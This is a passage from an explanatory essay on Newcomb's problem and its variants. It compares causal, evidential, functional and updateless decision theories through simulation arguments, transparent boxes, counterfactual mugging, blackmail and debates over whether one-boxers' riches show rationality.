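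His reply is consistent but has an odd consequence. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate, the two variants are equally common, and agreeing to the test is no evidence of which variant she has. A free test followed by two-boxing is then worth $501,000 on average, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000 according to EDT. An evidential theorist should therefore refuse even a free test, and should pay to avoid hearing the result.

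Koppel's forward calculation supports two-boxing here, as it did when the predictor looked only at schooling. A churchgoer who had trained herself to one-box would still be on the same membership list.

FDT is harder to apply because, as Neal points out, the predictor has no model of the participant's decision function, only records of what other people did. If FDT recommends taking two boxes, its followers mostly end up with $1,000 and can't cite their winnings as a reason to prefer it to CDT. FDT could recommend taking one box if imagining a different output from the participant's function also meant imagining that earlier participants had chosen differently, but Neal finds that supposition extravagant.

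### Predicting by simulation

Neal doubts that a predictor could ever reach an accuracy like 99.99% using statistics. A person's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface, or whether her pencil breaks while she is doing the arithmetic. He argues that to foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail, then simulate her thoughts and the room she will be thinking in before she gets there. Nobody can do this today. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal thinks a close one may be possible in principle.

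He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulated participant is conscious and has much the same thoughts as the real one. Someone thinking about the boxes then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict a person's choice would be to build a replica of her and watch what it does. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without asking whether the person making the choice might be one.

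A causal decision theorist who takes this possibility seriously has two cases to consider. If she is the real participant, the box is already full or empty, and taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not filled the box yet and will do so only if she takes one box, so one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. Let p be her probability that she is the simulation. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

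p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,001,000 × p − $1,000.

With one simulation and one real participant, Neal sets p at 1/2, and one-boxing is better by $499,500. It remains better whenever p is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. EDT also recommends one-boxing, with an advantage of almost $999,000 if the predictor is nearly perfect. The EDT figure is about twice as large because an evidential theorist expects the other version of herself to make the same choice, while a causal theorist counts only the effects of her own choice.

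None of this requires the agent to influence the past. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which makes the same case for one-boxing, objected that simulating a decision is just a form of backward causation. The reply was that the agent may be the simulation, in which case she chooses first and the predictor responds to her choice.

The argument assumes that the simulated participant cares about the real one's money. She can't spend any of it, and the predictor will presumably switch her off once she has chosen. If she didn't care about the real participant, only the case in which she is real would matter to her, and CDT would recommend two boxes as usual. Neal considers such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly the same as the real participant's and who is never sure that she isn't that person. A little concern is enough. If p is 1/2, one-boxing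 is still better as long as she would, if simulated, value a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent.

### When several simulations vote

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three of them and go by the majority. Neal supposes that all four versions of the participant, three simulated and one real, randomise in the same way, each taking one box with probability p. (In this calculation, p is no longer the probability of being simulated.) The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the expected payoff is

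$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p).

This peaks at $1,000,000.08 when p is about 0.99983, so randomising gains eight cents over always taking one box. The gain comes from occasionally picking up the extra $1,000 in the real room, while a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority of the three.

Suppose the participant is certain that her other versions will take one box. If she is one of the simulations, her vote can't change the majority. If she is the real participant, which has a probability of 1/4, taking one box costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, by an expected margin of $250. It recommends one-boxing only if there is a small chance that the other two simulations will disagree, which would make her vote decisive. Neal takes this to refute the idea that a person and her simulations are really one agent who must always make the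 same choice.

### Can beliefs about being simulated always rescue CDT?

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this approach extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one with the highest expected payoff before the problem begins, when a policy is treated as evidence about whatever is correlated with it. "Anthropics" here means an agent's beliefs about which of several similar beings she is.

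They begin with a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. We can model it as tossing a fair coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent then has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and remembers no earlier waking. "Halfers" treat heads and tails as equally likely and arrive at 1/4. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each of three positions (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails). These numbers are equal, so thirders arrive at 1/3.

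Both answers favour taking one box, but the thirders' answer matches the comparison of policies exactly. With p = 1/3, one-boxing is better by about $332,667 each time an agent chooses. There are 1.5 agents on average, so the total advantage is 1.5 × $332,667, or $499,000. This equals the difference between the two policies' expected payoffs in advance, which are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

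Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, CDT with the thirders' probabilities always permits the best policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this to other kinds of dependence. They can model some of these exactly as a predictor that runs several simulations and responds to what the simulations do. For the rest, they weight each part of the world by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and treat that weight as the agent's probability of being that part. This works whenever the response is smooth.

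CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when no small shift toward any action would raise the expected payoff, as calculated in advance. The best policy always meets this condition, but worse ones may too. When three simulations vote, an agent who expects all her other versions to take both boxes can't change the majority, so CDT also permits her to take both every time and leave with $1,000. In their variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT permits cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy, but also with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst.

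The results require the predictor's response to be at least continuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that if it can jump, there is a problem in which CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable here if they give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The response of Nozick's Being jumps, since it fills the opaque box for someone certain to take only that box but leaves it empty for someone who would do so 99.9% of the time. The theorems also assume that separate choices made under the same policy are randomized independently.

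### Is she entitled to the doubt?

One objection is that a predictor need not simulate anyone. Neal's claim that high accuracy requires simulation is plausible for a whole population that includes people who waver, but a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict without a simulation. The argument still works if the agent thinks simulation is unlikely. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulates people, a halfer's probability of being the simulation is 0.5%, five times the threshold above which CDT recommends taking one box. The argument fails only if she can practically rule simulation out, as she can when she knows that the predictor uses church lists.

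Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction even then. If she believes that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, however it works. This is much less convincing, because she is looking at two boxes and thinking about them, and an entry in a table of statistics does neither. Their results also suggest that her probabilities of being simulated are not ordinary beliefs. A model with one simulation and a model with two, one of which the predictor ignores, give her different probabilities but permit the same policies, so no evidence about the predictor could help her choose between them.

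The same mathematics applies to a predictor and a smoking lesion. If an agent treats the lesion as depending on her policy, she could give up smoking on the grounds that she might herself be the lesion. She would need a reason from outside the mathematics to decide which correlations should affect her choice.

Another objection is that the problem changes if the agent might be a simulation. In the standard version, the agent knows that the predictor has already set the box's contents, and someone who may be a simulation doesn't know this. Neal accepts that one could read the rules this way, but says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible. An honest host can't fix this by telling the real participant that she is real. If the simulation hears the same announcement, the participant learns nothing from it. If the simulation hears something else, a causal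 decision theorist will take one box when simulated and two when real, and the predictor will be wrong about her.

Someone who rejects functionalism can answer more simply that a simulation would have no experiences, so she knows she isn't one. Neal says that she should then treat the simulator like any other statistical predictor and take both boxes. But if she would otherwise put p at 1/2, then under CDT she should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.8% sure that a simulation would have no experiences.

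### What is left for the decision rule to do

If the agent has this doubt, she can reach one-boxing by setting a single act. She doesn't need to choose a procedure, suppose that she had bound herself earlier, or imagine a computation with a different output. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories like Spohn's and FDT, in which one decision influences both the forecast and the act. An agent who might be a simulation influences only the forecast if she is simulated, and only the act if she is real.

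The best choice therefore depends on how the predictor works as well as on what the agent sets:

| What the predictor does | Set the act | Set the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses facts that her rule does not affect | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Reads her rule, without a conscious simulation | Two boxes | One box |
| Simulates her so well that she can't tell which she is | One box | One box |

Whether she sets her act or her rule matters only in the middle row. Neal finds it hard to say whether any predictor belongs there, since it would have to be too good to be using only categories but not good enough to create a conscious being. But a statistical predictor can belong there too. If it sorts people by their answers to an exam question about the smoking lesion, someone who had learned a different decision theory before the exam would have given a different answer and received a different forecast,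 although nobody simulated her.

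## What changes when the agent can see what is in the boxes?

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor examines the agent as before, but now it forecasts how she would respond to seeing a million dollars in the second box. If it expects her to take only that box, it puts the million in. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. She then sees what is in both boxes and chooses. MacDermott and colleagues credit this variant, called transparent Newcomb, to Gibbard and Harper.

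In the original problem, an agent who reasons forward from her decision rule can start her calculation before the forecast without ignoring any evidence, because she can't learn anything about the forecast from a closed box. When she can see inside the second box, she can learn almost everything about the forecast, so starting before it means ignoring that evidence.

### Why CDT and EDT both take two boxes

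If the agent sees the million, she can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If she sees an empty box, she can have $1,000 or nothing. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way.

An evidential decision theorist now also takes both boxes. When the second box was opaque, one-boxing was evidence that it contained the million. An agent who can see the contents already knows whether it does, so her choice gives her no further evidence.

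Both theorists can expect to do badly. The predictor foresees 99% of the time that they would take both boxes on seeing the million, so their expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

If someone had offered them a contract beforehand that bound them to take one box whenever the second was full, both would have signed. The contract leaves them free to take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, so it is worth

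0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can earn this amount without a contract if she acts as she would have bound herself to act. We can adapt the six-line program to show how. The agent can now see either a full box or an empty one, so her rule must cover both cases.

```
error      = true with probability 0.01
rule       = an answer for a full box and an answer for an empty box
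prediction = the answer for a full box, or its opposite if error is true
contents   = $1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise $0
act        = the rule's answer for the contents she sees
payoff     = contents, plus $1,000 if act is "two"
```

There are four rules that don't randomise. If we put each of them in the second line and run the program forward, we get these expected payoffs:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
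|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The agent first picks the best rule, then does what it prescribes for what she sees. If she sees the million, she takes one box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls this policy selection. Such a theory is updateless, because the agent picks her rule before she updates her beliefs on what she sees. This is one of two ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and Gauthier and Meacham had similar ideas.

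An updateless agent still uses what she observes. If her best rule is to take an umbrella when it rains, she follows it by looking out of the window. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that responding to each observation as it comes is usually the best policy. Choosing a policy in advance leads to different actions from responding to each observation when somebody else acts on a forecast of how she would respond.

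To take one box after seeing that the box in front of her is full, the agent has to set her rule and also leave the observation out of the calculation. If she sets the rule but conditions on the full box, she considers only the cases in which it is full, and in those cases a rule of taking both earns $1,001,000. Of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues classify, the three that use the observation recommend taking both boxes, and the three updateless ones recommend taking one.

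### Where the narrow sense of "counterfactual" comes in

Koppel's account of the original problem also applies to this one and still uses only forward reasoning. But the agent's calculation now includes a 1% chance of an empty box while she is looking at a full one. Either she is ignoring something she knows, or she is giving weight to what she would have received in a situation she knows is not hers. She does not have to do either in the original problem. Someone can therefore consistently take one box when it is closed and both boxes when they are open, as evidential decision theorists do.

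There is one way around this choice, but it works only if the predictor simulates people. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* remarks that an updateless agent acts as if she couldn't tell whether she is really making the observation or is only part of somebody's prediction. If the simulation is detailed enough, she really can't tell. The million she sees may then be simulated, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to leave the $1,000.

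A calculation can use an observation without being counterfactual in the narrow sense. A causal decision theorist who sees the million takes it as given and then sets her act. The contents of the box don't depend on her act, so her calculation is still an ordinary intervention. The updateless calculation is also an ordinary intervention, but it uses no observation.

The agent reasons counterfactually in the narrow sense when she infers background facts from what she sees and then imagines changing something that affected what she saw. For example, an agent who sees the million can ask what she would have had under a different rule.

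Suppose she knows that her rule is to take one box on seeing the million. The box is full, so the predictor made no error. If we hold that fact fixed and change her rule to taking both, the predictor reads her correctly again, leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000. But suppose she knows that her rule is to take both. Then a full box means the predictor made an error. If we hold the error fixed and change her rule to taking one, the predictor misreads her again and leaves the box empty, so she gets the $1,000 in the other box instead of $1,001,000.

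| Calculation by an agent who sees the million | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Set the act, holding the contents fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Set the rule, and condition on the full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Set the rule, without using the observation | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Narrow counterfactual, if her rule is to take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Narrow counterfactual, if her rule is to take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

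Here the rules differ only in what she does when the second box is full. If it is empty, she takes both boxes under either rule. As in the earlier program, a single error variable covers both rules.

The last two rows favour whichever rule the agent already has, because a full box is evidence that the predictor's reading, right or wrong, benefited her. The narrow counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to which rule to have. An updateless agent instead arrives at one-boxing by ignoring the evidence that the counterfactual starts from.

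### Agents who defy the forecast

In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts only whether the agent will take one box, not how she would respond to a full one. Suppose she takes both boxes if she sees the million and one box if she doesn't. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and she takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so these versions cannot include both this agent and an accurate predictor.

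An agent with the opposite rule takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, so either forecast will turn out to be correct. We therefore can't work out from the predictor's accuracy which forecast it makes, or whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. This is a problem because her rule came out best in the table.

Meacham excludes contrary agents by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it was about what she would do on seeing a full box. An agent with the opposite rule would take only the full box, so an accurate predictor gives her the million.

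The change also keeps the causal graph free of cycles, because the forecast now depends on the agent's rule and not on her act. MacDermott and colleagues add that the problem arises even without causal assumptions, since a contrary agent would also falsify the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where she takes only one box.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong observes that if the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees the million can infer that she will take one box. Only one choice is consistent with the facts, so it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do.

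Leong works out a reply in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him there. In Leong's version, being left behind costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000, and paying costs $50. A driver who predicts perfectly never picks up someone who wouldn't pay. Asking what such a person would do in town therefore assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows.

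Leong proposes that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an *input* that represents being in town. We can feed a program a description of a situation it could never be in, and it will still produce an output. In the same way, "she would refuse to pay" can be true of someone whom no perfect driver would bring to town. We could instead suppose that the driver makes a mistake once in 10,000 times and imagine that this is one of those mistakes, but Leong doesn't want to rely on this because an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one.

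Leong later realised that updateless decision theory already works much like this, since its rules include answers to inputs that the agent could never truthfully receive. *A Short Note on UDT* points out that the method was designed for cases where an agent never reaches a situation because of how she would respond to some input, not for cases where something else keeps her out, such as someone who admits only agents with a particular source code.

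### Paying after a lost coin toss

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind usually gets a million dollars for being the kind of person who would do so. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which an agent who is asked to pay gets nothing for being the kind of person who would pay. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay when asked after tails.

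Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has already landed, and paying will only cost you $100. Nesov closes the obvious loopholes. You knew nothing about the game until after the toss, so you had no chance to bind yourself. You will never meet Omega again. He even stipulates that the coin was bound to land tails in nearly all parallel worlds, in case you hoped that some other version of you was collecting the money.

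CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because once you know that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes nor indicates anything good. An updateless agent pays. In Newcomb's problem, people who act as if they had bound themselves tend to find a full box, but here someone who does so ends up $100 poorer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "observation counterfactual" for imagining how things would be if one had observed something different. You reason this way if you start from the tails you saw, keep your own character as it is, change the coin to heads, and work out that Omega would have rewarded you. This is a counterfactual in the narrow sense. You can calculate the $4,950 without it, by going forward from before the toss, but that calculation can't explain why you should still count the $10,000 when you know you won't get it.

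*Embedded Agency* also describes a card game with the same structure and no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob knows how she thinks. If her card is low and she shows it, p drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

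With a low card in her hand, Alice can save 25 cents by showing it. If she hides it, she gives up that saving to protect herself in the case where she holds a high card, which she knows she doesn't. Most card players would understand why she might do this, but they usually play many hands and so have an ordinary reason not to become predictable. In a single hand, hiding the low card helps Alice only if Bob already knows that she would hide it, and her decision to hide it doesn't cause him to know this.

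### A toss on which payers always gain

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can say that payers are worse off in the only world there is. Leong and another LessWrong contributor, Cousin_it, independently devised a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma to block this reply. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks you for $100 *either way*. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

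| Your rule | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The name fits because the person who sees heads and the person who would have seen tails are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Refusing to pay on heads saves you $100 whatever you would have done on tails, and vice versa. But however the coin lands, someone who reasons this way ends up with nothing, while someone who always pays ends up with $9,900. Leong concludes that it can't be right to consider only the possibilities consistent with what you know.

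A critic replied that you can pay here without caring about the toss that didn't happen. You know that the coin landed heads and that Omega has predicted what you would have done on tails. You probably decide in much the same way in both cases, so paying now is evidence that you will actually receive $10,000. An evidential decision theorist could pay for this reason, just as she cooperates with her twin, but the reason doesn't apply in the original mugging, where no such money is coming.

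This seems right, and Leong accepted that paying in his variant doesn't commit anyone to paying in Nesov's. He suggested making the price $200 on tails, so that an agent couldn't assume she would give the same answer to both requests. That weakens the connection between the answers, but many people would still treat one as good evidence of the other. The case is more of a problem for someone who holds the prediction fixed, as a causal decision theorist does, than for someone who only updates on what she sees.

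### Should an agent ignore what she has learned?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that taking only one box looks strange when the contents are visible, but they argue that it is precisely equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the town, she is safe, just as the agent who sees the million can already count on having it. Many people still think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be partly because it would be wrong to cheat someone who had saved your life. A fair comparison would need a driver to whom she owes nothing.

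They also appeal to a common principle in economics, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information. An evidential decision theorist violates it. She expects $990,000 with a closed box but only $11,000 with a transparent one, so if somebody offers, before the forecast, to make the box transparent, she should pay up to $979,000 to keep it closed. An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid seeing the money. The argument has less force against a causal decision theorist in this case, because she takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not she can see inside.

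Blackmail gives a more practical reason to be updateless. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an automated trader faces a researcher who has read its source code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million to stop it. He will release the virus only if he is confident the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. An updateless trader has a policy of refusing to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it.

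Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this kind of advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you but wants only a single payment of $1, and you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A person known to refuse would probably not have been threatened, but you have been, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". The blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, so even someone with a policy of refusing can be threatened. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

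Schwarz also thinks there are better ways to discourage blackmailers. A person with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so a blackmailer who understood her would leave her alone. She would still be choosing the act with the best effects, given what she knows and cares about. This is a plausible account of how people resist threats, but it doesn't extend to the box case, where his proud agent cares about the money and takes both boxes.

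In another of his cases, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make you miserable, but you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having one. This reasoning requires you to set aside the fact that you exist, which is about as certain as anything you know. The objection does not apply to every updateless theory. Updateless CDT lets you remain childless, because in a physical causal model your decision rule has no effect on your father's.

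Even someone who is willing to be updateless must decide which earlier point of view to adopt. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability, before you meet either of them, that you will meet No-mega and not Omega. A policy of paying is better only if

$4,950 × (1 − p) > $10,000 × p,

that is, if p is below about 33%. Another commenter objected that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega is standing in front of you. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that fact, or at least she needs some principle for deciding which facts belong to her starting point and which ones she learned later.

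According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Alice can do this before she draws a card, because only two situations are possible. A person who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed never had a view about how likely such an offer was. She has to form one afterwards, when she already knows which answer will cost her $100.

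## How should one-boxing and two-boxing be scored?

People who pay Omega after losing the toss end up $100 poorer, but people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up rich. Many one-boxers think this settles the argument. Both groups can work out beforehand that one-boxers will leave with far more money on average. Since both groups want only money, a theory that predictably leaves its followers with less of it looks like a bad theory.

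Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named the argument after the taunt that two-boxers hear: if they are so smart, why aren't they rich? He accepted that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but replied that he had never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time he chose, the box was empty, and he could affect only whether he left with $1,000 or nothing. In his view, the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that someone who is good at predicting irrationality and rewards it will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", because "rewarded" suggests that the irrational choice brings about the money.

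### Could a predictor punish one-boxers too?

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral. He tried to prove that they do and couldn't. It seems that they should, because a good enough predictor could surely leave the money for people who are going to choose irrationally, whatever rational choice turns out to be.

He imagined that the predictor instead leaves a million only if it expects the agent to go against EDT, and that it tells her this. Under EDT, she should take one box if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. There are three possibilities.

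1. EDT recommends one box. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, so the million almost certainly goes with taking both boxes, and EDT recommends both.
2. EDT recommends both boxes. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so the million almost certainly goes with taking one box, and EDT recommends one.
3. EDT rates the options equally. The predictor then never leaves a million, so the difference in probability is zero and not 0.001, and the options aren't equal after all.

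The story is impossible because each possibility contradicts itself. Once an agent knows that a choice goes with a million dollars, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends that choice because making it is good news. A predictor can therefore make evidential theorists poor only if they don't expect it, whereas two-boxers know exactly what to expect.

Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. Bales also concludes in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the argument from riches leads to deadlock.

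The proof is a weaker defense of evidential theorists than it might seem, because it concerns only what they expect at the moment of choice. When both boxes are transparent, evidential theorists can foresee a week in advance that they will take both and that the second box will probably be empty.

### Whose winnings may we compare?

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* uses the transparent boxes in a dialogue between two game-show contestants. Erica has taken one box and won a million dollars, while Chloe has taken both and won a thousand. Chloe complains that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She reminds Erica of an earlier round with transparent boxes, in which both of them saw that the million was missing. Another contestant, Fred, saw the million and took only that box. Erica thinks he was foolish to leave the $1,000 behind, but he won far more than she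 did in that round. Chloe asks why Fred's riches aren't evidence that he chose rationally if Erica's are evidence that she did.

Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices, because he could see a million dollars and she could see an empty box. She thinks it is fair to compare people only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. This is a reasonable answer for an evidential theorist, but an updateless theorist would say that Fred chose well. Both theorists defend one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer, but they disagree about what has to be equal for that comparison to be fair. Chloe also requires the contents of the box to be equal.

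They still disagree after setting aside luck in a single round. The show's predictor is 90% reliable. Suppose each of them plays many times, so that her average winnings come close to her expected winnings. We can then compare how one-boxing and two-boxing would do if the box were full as often as it is for a one-boxer, and again if it were full as often as it is for a two-boxer.

| Average winnings per round | Box full as often as for a one-boxer (90%) | Box full as often as for a two-boxer (10%) |
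|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe accept all four figures. Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, the amounts the two of them would actually make. Chloe compares figures within a column, where taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. She thinks this gives both players the same opportunities. But treating the contents of the box as an opportunity that must stay the same means holding them fixed while varying the choice, as CDT does. Erica lets the contents vary with the choice, as EDT does. So neither comparison gives the other side an independent reason to change its mind.

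Chloe's test also has trouble with a different game. A contestant chooses between a black door and a white one, and the predictor, which is 80% reliable here, puts $100 behind the door it expects her not to choose. If she always picks black, she makes $20 a round on average, but she would have averaged $80 by picking white with the money in the same places. So picking black fails Chloe's test, and by symmetry so does picking white. Choosing at random doesn't help if the predictor can foresee the result of whatever does the randomising in her brain, because she still averages only $20.

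Chloe finally gives up the idea that rational people end up with the most wealth, and proposes instead that they create the most. We can measure this by taking what an option earns and subtracting what the other option would have earned with the money in the same place. By this measure, a two-boxer creates $1,000 a round and a one-boxer loses $1,000. Either door loses $60, so neither is worse than the other. This version connects rationality with riches and no longer makes every option irrational, but it depends on what the agent would have earned with the contents unchanged. Erica has no reason to accept it unless she already accepts the two-boxer's counterfactuals.

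### Scoring acts and scoring rules

The dialogue *Why one-box?* describes two-boxers as crediting a decision only with the winnings it causes, not with those that come from what kind of agent the predictor examined. By this measure, one-boxers are the winning *agents* even though one-boxing isn't the winning *decision*.

The dispute seems to be about more than words, even if one side uses "rational" for a good rule and the other uses it for a good act. One reply in the discussion after the dialogue is that the two sides would act differently if they faced real boxes. Two people who only meant different things by "bank" would end up in the same place once they had explained themselves.

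Another commenter thinks that two-boxers don't take the stakes seriously, and asks what they would do if the predictor offered to spare their daughter's life instead of paying them a million dollars. Few parents would then want to be known as two-boxers. But raising the stakes also strengthens the intuition for two-boxing. Suppose the transparent box holds the medicine that will save a two-boxer's daughter, and the opaque box either does or doesn't hold enough to save a thousand strangers. If she takes only the opaque box, her daughter dies, and the opaque box holds the same number of doses as before.

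A more general objection to scoring rules is that being irrational can be beneficial. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which sides with Derek Parfit against Gauthier on this question, describes a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. If such a demon existed, it would be better to be irrational, but bad reasoning would still be bad. In another example, somebody rewards you whenever you sincerely believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument, but the argument remains fallacious despite the reward.

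One-boxers usually answer that these tests are unfair in a way that Newcomb's problem is not. The demon punishes people for how they think, whatever they do, while the predictor responds only to which boxes it expects them to take. It will pay anyone it expects to take one box, whether they are an evidential theorist, a follower of FDT or somebody who just dislikes transparent boxes. This shows that the predictor isn't prejudiced against causal decision theory as such, but it doesn't answer Lewis. He could agree that the predictor would have paid anyone it expected to take one box and still point out that it had already decided not to pay him by the time he came to choose.

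Can we defend scoring decision rules by their results without first assuming that one-boxing is right? Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as measuring a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. This is a natural way to judge a decision theory, since it is a general method and we normally judge methods by their results. We judge a surgeon's technique by whether her patients recover, but we wouldn't credit it with recoveries that happened because the hospital sent its healthiest patients to surgeons known to use it. Before we can count the million as a result of the one-boxing rule, we have to decide whether the predictor's response to the rule is like a patient's recovery or like the hospital's choice of patients.

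Scoring acts also has a natural defence, which is that a person at the boxes has to act now and can no longer choose her upbringing. This assumes that her options differ only in what happens from now on. But a follower of FDT thinks that by deciding what to do, she also settles the output that the predictor worked out last week.

The description of the game alone doesn't settle which target to use, so it matters who needs the score. Both camps give the same answer to a parent, teacher or programmer who can act before the predictor does, as with the lawyer's contract. They give different answers only to a person who is already at the boxes.

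### Can we just count?

Some one-boxers think that this argument comes from asking about counterfactuals. *Decisions are not about changing the world* recommends listing the possible worlds, giving each a probability and a payoff, and seeing which kind of agent does best. On this view, an agent learns from her "decision" which world she has been living in, but doesn't change that world.

With a perfect predictor, there are only two possible worlds. In one, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and in the other, she takes both and gets $1,000. There is no world where she takes both and gets $1,001,000, so she doesn't need to consider it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, there are four possible worlds. Among 1,000 one-boxers, 990 find the million, and among 1,000 two-boxers, only 10 do. These are facts about actual people, and we can state them without supposing that anyone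 had chosen differently.

The smoking lesion problem shows that the method is incomplete. *Decisions are not about changing the world* lists eight possible worlds for this problem, one for each combination of having the lesion or not, smoking or not, and developing cancer or not. It assumes that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, and concludes that an agent who smokes has a higher expected payoff than one who refrains.

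We can check this by counting. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people have the lesion, and 450 of them smoke, as do 50 of the 500 without it. As before, smoking is worth $1,000 to those who enjoy it and survival is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, and people without it have a 99% chance.

| | Share with the lesion | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, as they are | 90% | $108,900 |
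| Non-smokers, as they are | 10% | $892,000 |
| Smokers, if the lesion were equally common in both groups | 50% | $500,500 |
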